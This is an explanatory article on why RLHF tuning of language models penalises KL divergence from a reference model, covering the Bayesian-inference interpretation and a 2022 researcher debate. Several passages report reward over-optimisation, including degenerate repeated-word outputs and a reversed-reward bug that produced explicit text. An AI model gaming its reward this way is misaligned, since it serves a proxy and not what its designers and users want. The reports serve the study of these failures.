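# Staying close to the pretrained distribution or optimising a reward: a dispute about how to tune language models

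## The pretrained distribution, the reward and the penalty between them

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes new text by drawing from those probabilities. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to a very large body of human writing until it predicts well how a text continues. In tuning (also called fine-tuning or post-training), they adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems. Much of tuning relies on reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward the actions that scored well.

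The classic recipe subtracts a penalty from that reward, which grows as the tuned model moves away from the original model. Researchers disagree about what the penalty is for. Some see it as a safeguard against a faulty reward and would drop it once the reward captures what people want. Others think the probabilities a model learned from human writing are valuable in themselves, so a tuned model should stay close to them even if nobody could find a fault in the reward.

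### A model as a distribution over texts

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list has 50,257 entries for GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tuned on human judgments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token on the list a probability of coming next. Pretraining repeatedly shows the model real text and changes its internal parameters to raise the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

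Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives a probability for a whole text:

p(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ given x₁) · … · p(xₙ given x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Suppose it gives "door" a probability of 0.2 after "She opened the", and "slowly" a probability of 0.05 after "She opened the door". The continuation "door slowly" then has probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The probabilities of all continuations of a given length add up to one, so the model is a probability distribution over texts, and each answer a user sees is one draw from it. The pretrained distribution is this distribution at the end of pretraining, before any tuning, and the model at that stage is called the base model. The pretrained distribution is also called the web-text prior. In statistics, a prior is what one assumes before seeing new evidence.

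A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base. The output starts with George W. Bush and continues with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and some calendar facts about 2009. The base model is working correctly here, since plenty of web pages read like this. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

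Good prediction and good output are different targets. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that training a model to match human text does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. This training also pushes the model to put probability on everything people wrote, including the bad parts.

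### From human comparisons to a reward

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out the three-step procedure that became the template for tuning chat models. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, and hired about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it works by next-token prediction just as pretraining does, only on a small, chosen set of texts. Next, on some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' responses from best to worst, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is itself a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number r. The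 fitting makes differences in r predict human choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If A scores two points higher, it is 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so the team could shift the scale to make the contractors' own examples average zero.

In the last step, the model from step one generated responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of responses that scored well. At the largest size, the contractors preferred the resulting model's output (InstructGPT) to GPT-3's in 85% of direct comparisons.

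The third step increases a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designers want. The reward model approximates the contractors' judgments from a limited sample. Those judgments approximate what is good for the user, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Other kinds of tuning use a verifiable reward, which comes from a check such as whether the final answer is correct or the output passes a test.

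### The objective, and how KL divergence works

Reinforcement learning on the reward alone would let the model go wherever the score is highest. The usual objective therefore has a second term. Write x for a prompt, y for a response, π for the model under tuning and π_ref for the reference model, a frozen copy from which distance is measured:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the responses that π itself produces. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. According to *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), if β is too large, the tuned model barely differs from the reference and tuning achieves little. If β is too small, the model fits the quirks of the reward and its responses become less coherent and less relevant to the topic. *RL with KL penalties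 is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as updating the reference model on evidence.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

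Take a model that can answer only "yes" or "no". The reference gives each answer 0.5, and the tuned model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Then

KL(tuned ‖ reference) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats

KL(reference ‖ tuned) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51 nats

The order matters, which is one reason why KL is not a distance in the strict sense, although people who train models often call it one. More extreme cases make the difference plainer:

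| Reference (yes / no) | Tuned (yes / no) | KL(tuned ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.999999 / 0.000001 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.999999 / 0.000001 | 0.69 | 6.21 |

The tuning objective uses the divergence in the third column. In the second and third rows, the tuned model says "no" half the time although the reference almost never does. Each further tenfold cut in the reference's probability for "no" adds about 1.15 nats, without limit, and the divergence would be infinite if the reference gave "no" zero probability. In the last row, the tuned model almost stops giving an answer that the reference gave half the time. This adds 0.69 nats, and dropping the answer completely would add no more. So the penalty falls much more heavily on new behaviour than on behaviour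 that disappears.

Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, amount to minimising KL divergence with the data distribution as the first argument, so the loss is high when a model gives almost no probability to something people actually wrote. Pretraining thus spreads a model's probability over everything in its corpus, but the penalty in the tuning objective does not by itself require the model to stay as spread out.

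It does have some effect in that direction, though, which a rearrangement brings out:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + average of ln π_ref(y)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so subtracting the penalty rewards the tuned model both for varied output and for output to which the reference model assigns high probability. Without the entropy term, the best policy would always produce the single highest-scoring text.

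Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. They let the tuned model write a response, score each token under both models and add up the differences in log-probability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, which applies the penalty at each token and the reward once, at the end of the response. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats when they tuned GPT-2 to write cheerful continuations 24 tokens long. At 10 nats, a typical sample is about 22,000 times more probable under the tuned model than under the reference.

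### Where the penalty came from

Jaques, Gu and colleagues brought the idea to sequence generation in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They pretrained small recurrent neural networks on melodies and on written codes for molecules. They then used reinforcement learning to reward melodies that obeyed rules of music theory and molecules that resembled usable drugs, while penalising KL divergence from a frozen copy of the pretrained network. The method came from control theory, where researchers had studied agents that pursue a reward while staying as close as possible to some prior behaviour.

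They gave three reasons for the penalty. It preserved what the network had learned from data, kept the samples diverse, and guarded against rewards that "cannot be fully trusted". They also criticised earlier work that used pretraining only to start reinforcement learning, then let the reinforcement learning overwrite the original model. They thought this was acceptable if the reward specified the task completely, but their own rewards did not, since a set of rules for melodies leaves out most of what makes a melody good. They did not completely trust the data either, because data has its own biases.

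Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to the human-feedback tuning of large pretrained language models. They too listed three purposes for it. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the model within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, where labelers picked the most cheerful or most vividly descriptive continuation of a book passage, it was also "an important part of the task definition". People judged the style, and staying close to the reference was supposed to keep the text coherent and relevant. When the team dropped the penalty and optimised an automatic sentiment score, two continuations of the same passage were both "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

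An accident in the same project showed that staying close to human text kept the output readable but did not make it good. A bug reversed the direction of the reward while training still pulled the model toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, fluently, however innocent the opening.

Later papers gave fewer reasons for the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, still argued that it deters the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. They dropped the reason about defining the task, presumably because their labelers judged whole summaries, including their coherence. Ouyang and colleagues gave one reason, to limit over-optimisation, which means raising the proxy reward past the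 point where performance on the real goal starts to fall.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives almost no reason for the penalty beyond precedent. It sets the coefficient at 0.001 and adds that the term "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The penalty was indeed small. Divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty came to less than 0.1 points of reward, and a gap of 0.1 points corresponds to a preference of 52.5% against 47.5%. According to Lambert's lecture, several recipes for models that use tools had dropped the term by 2026.

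Over six years, the published argument for the penalty moved from preserving what the model learned from its data toward protecting an imperfect reward. This shift does not settle which argument is right, because the later teams were building products and assistants and had little reason to ask what they would do with a perfect reward.

### What a tuned model stays close to

Both sides of the dispute tend to speak of staying close to "web text" or "human text", but these terms are imprecise. Pretraining corpora contain books and source code as well as web pages, and developers filter them, so a model that stays close to the pretrained distribution stays close to a version of human writing edited according to the developers' choices about what is worth predicting. Ouyang and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers used a language model to identify documents associated with a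 set of harmful phrases, then removed them. Models trained on the remaining documents wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse at prediction.

The reference model is usually a modified version of the pretrained model. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues first trained GPT-2 further on a collection of books. In all their experiments they also lowered the sampling temperature, which shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, and built that change into the reference. Stiennon and colleagues used a reference trained on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, and InstructGPT used one trained on the contractors' examples. The Anthropic team's reference already behaved much like a base model whose prompt opens with sample dialogues from a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the reference as "often the SFT model", meaning the model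 produced by supervised fine-tuning.

A small KL penalty in a published recipe is therefore weak evidence that the tuned model is close to the base model, and weaker evidence that it is close to human writing at large. In InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a separate term to the objective that rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text, because tuning had made it worse at some standard language tasks. The KL penalty served a different purpose and measured distance from the supervised model. Anyone who thinks the pretrained distribution is valuable in itself has to say whether they mean the corpus, the base model's version of it, or the supervised model that most penalties refer to.

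The two sides disagree about a case that no developer has yet faced, in which the reward captures everything people want from an output. If closeness matters only as a means to coherent text or as protection against mistakes in the reward, β should then go to zero. If closeness is valuable in itself, β should stay above zero, and the tuned model should give up some reward to stay near the pretrained distribution. The coherence that Ziegler and colleagues got from the penalty could support either side, because it can be seen as a benefit of closeness or as something the reward left out.

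## The argument that tuning is Bayesian updating

In Bayesian statistics, people revise their probabilities by a fixed rule when they receive new evidence. They multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true), then rescale the products to add up to one. The result is the posterior. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that tuning a language model with a KL penalty is the same kind of update. The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the ideal tuned model is the posterior. On this reading the penalty needs no separate justification, because Bayesian updating requires a prior.

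### Reward alone leads to a single output

Suppose a model can give three replies to a prompt. The reference model gives reply A with probability 0.70, reply B with 0.25 and reply C with 0.05, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the reference model's average reward is 0.35. Shifting probability from A or B to C raises the average, which peaks at 2 when the model always gives C. The same holds for a real model, which can produce an enormous number of texts. If one text has the highest reward, the best policy for reward alone puts all its probability on that text, a concentration called distribution collapse. If several texts tie for the highest reward, any way of dividing the probability among them is optimal.

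Korbak, Perez and Buckley distinguish collapse from two familiar problems in reinforcement learning, poor exploration and flawed rewards. Better exploration would not prevent collapse, since a training run that tried every possible text would still end on the top-scoring one. A better reward would not prevent it either. They write that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, people would not want a model that produced only the best text. They assert this premise more than they argue for it, and it drew objections as soon as the argument appeared online.

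In a footnote they allow that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best output. They answer that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor. But the most probable output need not be the one with the highest reward, so the second point gives little reason to hold back from optimising a reward one trusts.

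Collapse also happens in practice. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, tuned GPT-2 with a reward of 1 for any text that contained a chosen word and 0 otherwise. One of the words was "Paris", which appeared in about one in 2,000 of GPT-2's samples. Plain reinforcement learning produced a model that wrote a narrow range of texts and kept repeating "Paris", although a single mention already earned the full reward.

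The argument about optimal policies does not predict this. Countless texts that mention Paris tie for the top reward, so a model that wrote varied, ordinary prose with one "Paris" in each text would have been just as optimal. The example shows that the reward does not favour the varied model. Another run fits the argument better. Its reward was GPT-2's probability for the text, counted only if a classifier judged the text very positive. A reward like that usually has one maximum, and all 10,000 samples from the tuned model were the same sentence, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"

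### The target distribution

Now add the KL penalty. For a single prompt, the objective from the previous section is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The reward r(y) equals β times the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ) )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

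π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Then

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so the objective is highest at π\*, the target distribution. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove the equality in this form in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, and note that Ziegler and colleagues had already mentioned the formula for the target without deriving it. If a network cannot represent π\* exactly, the parameters with the highest objective are those that bring it closest to π\* in KL divergence.

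For the three replies, the calculation runs as follows.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| e^reward | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Reference probability × e^reward | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Target at β = 1 (divide by Z = 1.75) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Target at β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.00000003 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

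As β goes to zero, C takes everything, and as β grows without limit, the target returns to the reference. To check the equality itself, compare four models at β = 1:

| Model | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective | KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.209 |
| One third for each reply | 1.000 | 0.481 | 0.519 | 0.040 |
| The target | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.559 | 0 |
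| Always C | 2.000 | 2.996 | −0.996 | 1.555 |

In every row the last two columns add up to 0.559, which is ln Z. Always giving C earns the most reward, but at this β it scores worse than leaving the model untuned.

The "Paris" reward behaves differently as β shrinks. It multiplies the probability of every text that mentions Paris by the same factor, e^(1/β), so these texts keep their relative probabilities. In the limit, the target is GPT-2 conditioned on mentioning Paris, with all the variety of GPT-2's original texts about Paris. The Bayesian reading is strongest here, because reward alone cannot separate varied prose from a string of repeated words, while even a very small penalty favours the prose. The size of β still matters. At β = 1, the share of texts that mention Paris rises only from 0.05% to 0.14%, and β has to fall to about 0.13 before the share reaches half.

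### Bayes' rule and the evidence bound

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, a prior multiplied by a factor and then rescaled. To make it an instance of the rule, Korbak, Perez and Buckley introduce an event, "optimal", and set its probability given a reply y to e^r(y), with β set to 1. Since no probability can exceed one, they assume that rewards are never above zero. If a reward has an upper limit, subtracting that limit from every reward meets this condition and leaves the target unchanged. In the example, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the probabilities of "optimal" become 0.135, 0.368 and 1.

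The probability of "optimal", averaged over the reference model's replies, is 0.237. Statisticians call this average the evidence. Bayes' rule then gives reply C a posterior probability of 0.05 × 1 / 0.237 = 0.21, as before.

The tuning objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the evidence. The derivation multiplies and divides by π(y), then uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality):

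ln p(optimal) = ln Σ π(y) · [ π_ref(y) · e^r(y) / π(y) ]

≥ Σ π(y) · ln[ π_ref(y) · e^r(y) / π(y) ]

= average reward − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The last line is the tuning objective at β = 1. In the example, the log evidence is −1.441. With the shifted rewards, the reference model scores −1.650, the even split −1.481, and the target exactly −1.441. Training raises the objective toward the log evidence, which stays fixed, and the gap between them is KL(π ‖ π\*). Statisticians use the same technique, called variational inference, when they cannot compute a posterior directly and instead search a manageable family of distributions for the closest match.

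The derivation comes from a framework called control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that reinforcement learning with an added reward for entropy is equivalent to exact inference when the environment is deterministic, and to variational inference when it involves chance. When a language model only writes text, its environment is deterministic because each token is added to the text so far. Searching the web or talking to a person introduces chance, so the variational result applies.

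### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak, Perez and Buckley think the main benefit of their view is that it separates modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, from inference, which means finding a way to draw samples from it. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. If a chatbot must never swear, a developer can instead set the probability of every text with a swear word to zero and rescale the rest. In the three-reply example, banning reply A leaves B with 0.83 and C with 0.17, still in the ratio of five to one, and the calculation doesn't use β.

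A developer can reach the target by training, as KL-penalised tuning does, or by sampling. The simplest sampler is a filter that draws a reply from the reference model and keeps it with probability 0.135 if it is A, 0.368 if it is B and 1 if it is C. If it rejects the reply, it draws again. The replies it keeps follow the target at β = 1 exactly. The evidence is the share of the reference model's replies that the filter keeps. The filter needs about four draws for each reply it keeps at β = 1, and about 18 at β = 0.25.

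The separation helps with diagnosis, because a bad result can come from a bad target or from a failure to reach a good one. The second seems to have happened when Khalifa and colleagues ran the KL-penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues on the task of writing very positive text. One sentence made up 4,418 of 10,000 samples, and another 3,560. The reward took only the values 0 and 1, so the target should have kept GPT-2's relative probabilities for positive texts, as in the "Paris" case. One sentence about journalism can hardly have made up 44% of GPT-2's positive writing before tuning, so the training must have missed its target. With other rewards, the target itself can be collapsed.

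In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use the equivalence to improve agents they cannot train, such as commercial models available only through an online interface. They run several copies of an agent on the same task. A small, separately trained model estimates how much more reward each run is likely to earn, and the method periodically drops unpromising runs and duplicates promising ones. As the number of runs grows, the result approaches the target distribution, which has the untouched agent as its prior.

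The method beat prompting in simulated online shopping, science experiments and crafting. With enough computation, it also beat Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that needs access to a model's parameters. But Hwang and colleagues wanted only the best run from each batch, which they could pick by its reward. For that purpose, the prior supplies good candidates, and the posterior's variety has no further use.

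### Matching a distribution without reinforcement learning

Korbak, Perez and Buckley then ask whether reinforcement learning has anything to do with the success of KL-penalised tuning. Their main example is Generative Distributional Control, a method that Khalifa and colleagues proposed. Its user lists features of texts and the average value each should have. For instance, every text should be about sports, and half of the texts should mention a woman. Many distributions meet such requirements, and the method picks the unique one with the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model. If the requirement applies to every text, this distribution is the pretrained model conditioned on meeting the requirement.

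Training then draws texts from a proposal model, which at first is the pretrained model. It weights each text by the ratio of its target probability to its probability under the proposal, and raises the tuned model's probability for the text in proportion to this weight. Whenever the tuned model gets closer to the target than the proposal is, it replaces the proposal. This procedure lowers KL(target ‖ tuned), with the arguments in the same order as in pretraining.

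Korbak and colleagues show that the procedure resembles reinforcement learning only superficially. In both, the model produces texts, each text gets a score, and the model shifts toward high scores. But if the procedure maximised a reward, the reward of a text would have to be its unnormalised target probability divided by its probability under the tuned model. The average of that ratio over the tuned model's own texts equals Z for any tuned model, so tuning cannot increase it.

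Khalifa and colleagues compared the methods on 17 tasks with GPT-2. Plain reinforcement learning reached its maximum reward early, but it moved very far from GPT-2 and lost most of its variety. The KL-penalised method earned slightly more reward than the method Khalifa and colleagues proposed, but its output was less varied and its training less stable. Their method stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the most varied output, though some of its texts still missed the requirement when training stopped. It could also pursue goals for its output as a whole, such as the share of biographies that are about women. A version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7% of the time, and the method raised this to about 36%, short of the 50% goal.

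Korbak, Perez and Buckley use such results to make a "double dissociation" argument, a form familiar from neuropsychology. Maximising reward without distribution matching ruins the text, whereas distribution matching works well even when reward is not maximised. They conclude that distribution matching explains why KL-penalised tuning works, and that describing it as reinforcement learning adds nothing.

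The evidence doesn't fit the argument neatly. The KL-penalised method is supposed to succeed because it matches a distribution, but when the task was to write positive text, two sentences made up about 80% of its samples. Success also depends on the goal. The experiments measure divergence from GPT-2 and variety alongside reward, and a method designed to preserve GPT-2's distribution has an advantage on the first two. Someone who cared only about reward would have picked plain reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues themselves note that a model can trivially meet a requirement every time by generating one suitable sentence. The double dissociation explains how tuned models stay fluent and varied, but it assumes that variety is worth some loss of reward.

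### Where the likelihood comes from

The Bayesian reading depends on treating e^r(y) as a likelihood. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), a critique of the popular version of control as inference, describes probabilistic inference as a way to make sense of uncertain data with Bayes' rule. The three-reply example seems to contain no uncertain data. The developer knows every reward and every reference probability, and nobody has observed the event "optimal". Korbak, Perez and Buckley define the probability of that event as e^r(y).

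In some cases the definition yields an actual probability. They give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so that e^r(y) is the probability itself. If these probabilities are accurate, the target at β = 1 is the distribution obtained by drawing texts from the reference model and keeping the inoffensive ones, which is ordinary conditioning.

A reward model fitted to human comparisons is an intermediate case. Under the formula in the previous section, the odds that a person prefers C to A are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. The reference model gives odds of 14 to 1 for A over C. At β = 1, tuning multiplies the reference model's odds of C over A by the odds that a person prefers C, so the target's odds are 14/7.4, or about 1.9 to 1, for A over C. This is some reason to treat β = 1 as the natural setting for such a reward.

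Any other β raises the preference odds to the power 1/β. Setting β to 0.25 is equivalent to making the β = 1 update four times, as if four independent pieces of evidence had agreed. Anthropic's team set β to 0.001, which amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times. This multiplies the odds of a reply that leads by one point by e^1000, a number with 435 digits. That is hard to see as a considered judgment about the strength of the evidence. Such a target will usually put nearly all the probability on a single reply per prompt, so whatever variety the tuned model kept probably came from stopping training well short of the target.

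The proponents acknowledge this weakness. Korbak and colleagues call β a setting "without a clear meaning", and Korbak, Perez and Buckley admit that their view gives limited guidance on choosing such settings. They also note that their view does not explain why, in the Anthropic experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

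### Updating with a loss in place of a likelihood

A defender of the Bayesian reading can reply that updating does not need a likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, consider someone who wants to learn an unknown quantity, such as the median of a population, without a full model of how the data arise. This person chooses a loss that measures how badly each candidate value fits the data, then multiplies their prior belief in each value by e^(−loss) and rescales the results. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is ordinary Bayesian updating.

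The rule is based on coherence, the requirement that updating on two pieces of data one after the other should lead to the same beliefs as updating on them together. Bissiri and colleagues show that the updated beliefs must then minimise expected loss plus KL divergence from the prior. This is the tuning objective with β = 1 and the reward as the negative loss. The rule also covers information that has no probability model, such as an expert's remark that a quantity is close to zero. A contractor's rating of a reply could be used in the same way.

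The coherence property also holds for tuning. Suppose a developer tunes a model for helpfulness, uses the result as the new reference model, and tunes again for harmlessness with the same β. If both rounds reach their targets, the result is the same as tuning once on the sum of the two rewards.

This framework still leaves β to be chosen. Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge that a loss other than a negative log-likelihood can be multiplied by any positive weight, which corresponds to 1/β. They offer several ways to set this weight, such as matching the expected size of the two losses before any data arrive or judging how many observations the prior is worth, but they do not recommend one over the others.

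A more serious difficulty is that beliefs have to be about something. In their framework, the posterior concentrates around an unknown true value as data accumulate. The corresponding unknown in tuning would be which reply is best. But the reference model's 0.70 for reply A is not a 70% belief that A is the best reply. In a base model, it is roughly an estimate of how often people would write A in that context. Moreover, a posterior about which reply is best should narrow to a single reply as evidence comes in. Distribution collapse would then be a sign that learning had succeeded, the opposite of what Korbak, Perez and Buckley want to conclude.

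McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) offer a more modest interpretation in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* They prove that an update with a loss genuinely revises beliefs only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. The event "optimal" formally meets this condition, because Korbak, Perez and Buckley chose its probabilities so that it would. McAlinn and Takanashi argue that in all other cases the result is a "decision posterior", a rule for choosing at random among options. What looks like a prior is then a baseline rule, and departures from it are penalised.

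On this reading, the evidence loses its meaning. If a developer subtracts a further 3 from every reward in the example, the probability of "optimal" falls from 0.237 to 0.012, but the target does not change. Human comparisons fix only the differences between rewards, so they cannot determine which probability is right.

McAlinn and Takanashi also give a reason to use KL divergence to measure departures from the pretrained distribution. If a problem splits into independent parts, the solution to one part should not depend on the others, and KL is the only measure in a broad family that meets this requirement. The reason does not apply when the parts interact, as when a reward depends on the coherence of a whole essay.

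Their result about expected utility bears on the value of staying close to the pretrained distribution. Someone who ranks random choices only by the average value of their outcomes will always do at least as well with a single best option. A person who still prefers a spread-out distribution must therefore care about the distribution itself, not just the average quality of its outputs. McAlinn and Takanashi see nothing irrational in this preference, but the Bayesian formula only expresses it and doesn't justify it.

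### Any model can serve as the prior

The derivation of the target does not depend on the reference model having learned from human writing. It would also hold for a model trained only on spam, or for one that gives the three replies equal probability, in which case the target at β = 1 is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

Being a posterior also doesn't limit what a tuned model can look like. Any tuned model that gives every reply some probability is the exact posterior for the reward β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). For example, a model that gives C 99.8% of the time and the other two replies 0.1% each is the posterior at β = 1 for rewards of about 0, 1.03 and 9.55.

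The identity is still useful because it shows exactly what the penalty computes. Given a reference model, a reward and a β, anyone can write down the distribution that perfect tuning would reach, work out how it changes as β falls, and look for ways to sample from it with less compute. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), builds on the idea that alignment means conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the same result to treat feedback as a way of conditioning a model that predicts the world, and the prior of such a model can more plausibly be called a belief.

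The derivation does not show whether a developer should keep a particular prior. A developer with a perfect reward could accept the whole derivation and still let β go to zero. Korbak, Perez and Buckley keep β above zero because they start from the premise that nobody would want a model that produced only the best text.

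## Decision-maker or model of text: the dispute of 2022

In 2022 Korbak posted a summary of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* on an online forum for researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The comments contain the clearest early statement of the dispute. Several commenters rejected the premise that nobody would want a model that produced only the best text, even if the reward were perfect.

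### The exchange

As a co-author of the papers by Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang, Paul Christiano had helped bring the penalty into human-feedback tuning. He agreed with much of the post and liked its separation of modelling from inference. But he thought developers should often aim for a model with no randomness in its output, one that picks whatever looks best given its beliefs. Ideally, he thought, they would capture more accurately what they care about and then optimise that. Staying close to the original distribution felt to him like "more of a hack".

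He gave the example of someone who wants ten diverse samples from ten parallel runs of a model. He didn't see why staying close to web text would be a particularly good way to get them. In the long run he would reward diversity directly, but that is hard at first, so matching web text could serve as a shortcut.

Christiano still found the penalty useful because it keeps a model exploring during training and slows the model's changes enough for the reward model to keep up. He also speculated that slow change might protect the judgment of a human overseer with limited abilities. He expected a wide range of methods to work for these purposes, as another commenter, Jacob Hilton, had pointed out.

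Korbak replied with suggestions, most of them phrased as questions. Grounding a model in the knowledge, rules of reasoning and values that web text contains might be valuable in itself. Or web text might already be roughly in line with what people want, so that tuning only has to make an adjustment. Learning an adjustment should be easier than learning good behaviour from scratch, he suggested, because the reward model then has to be accurate only on text that resembles web text. He also doubted that anyone could have a perfect reward model, and said that a Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly.

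Kirk, a doctoral student at University College London, asked whether the argument still applied to agents, such as a model that queries a search engine or talks with a person while developers tune it. He thought people want such a model to be the best policy rather than a generative model, which reproduces the variety of its data. He also expected powerful future systems to take many steps in an environment, so he saw agents as the case that matters for alignment.

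Korbak granted much of this. A model that interacts with an environment has a separate distribution over actions for each situation, and reward maximisation would probably collapse each distribution onto the best action. "Arguably, that's what you want in RL," Korbak wrote. He concluded that the disagreement was mostly philosophical and depended on whether one wants a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a probability distribution over texts. If training on language is only a means of building a decision-maker, staying close to the pretrained distribution may have only instrumental value. But if someone wants an oracle, a conversational system that serves as a knowledge base and a common-sense reasoner, he suggested that staying close to the human knowledge and rules of inference in language might be "of inherent value".

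Kirk answered that the post had not really justified calling distribution collapse bad. Collapse onto a bad output is clearly bad, and often stalls learning as well, but the same is not clearly true of collapse onto the best output. If diversity is important, he wrote, it belongs in the objective or the algorithm. He regarded the penalty as an optimisation hack, but allowed that its success might have revealed that people had wanted the Bayesian posterior all along, which he considered an empirical question.

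Kirk later worked with Mediratta and colleagues on an empirical study of what each stage of tuning does to a model, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). In a talk on the work, Kirk and Mediratta described a trade-off in which reinforcement learning from human feedback generalised better to new inputs, while supervised fine-tuning kept more variety.

One more participant, Evan Hubinger, defended closeness on the ground that predicting the world well may be exactly what a developer wants.

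### Why a fixed reward never requires randomness

Christiano's claim that the best action is not random rests on a simple fact about averages. For a single reply to a single prompt, the expected reward is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y)

The objective is an average of the rewards, weighted by the model's probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so a model that always gives the highest-scoring reply does at least as well as any other. In the three-reply example, where A, B and C earn 0, 1 and 2, moving 0.1 of probability from B to C adds 0.1 to the average however common C already is, because the objective is linear in the probabilities.

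For a fixed reward on a single output, the best action never needs to be random. The claim that it "is never random" is slightly too strong, because several replies can share the top reward and choosing randomly among them is equally good.

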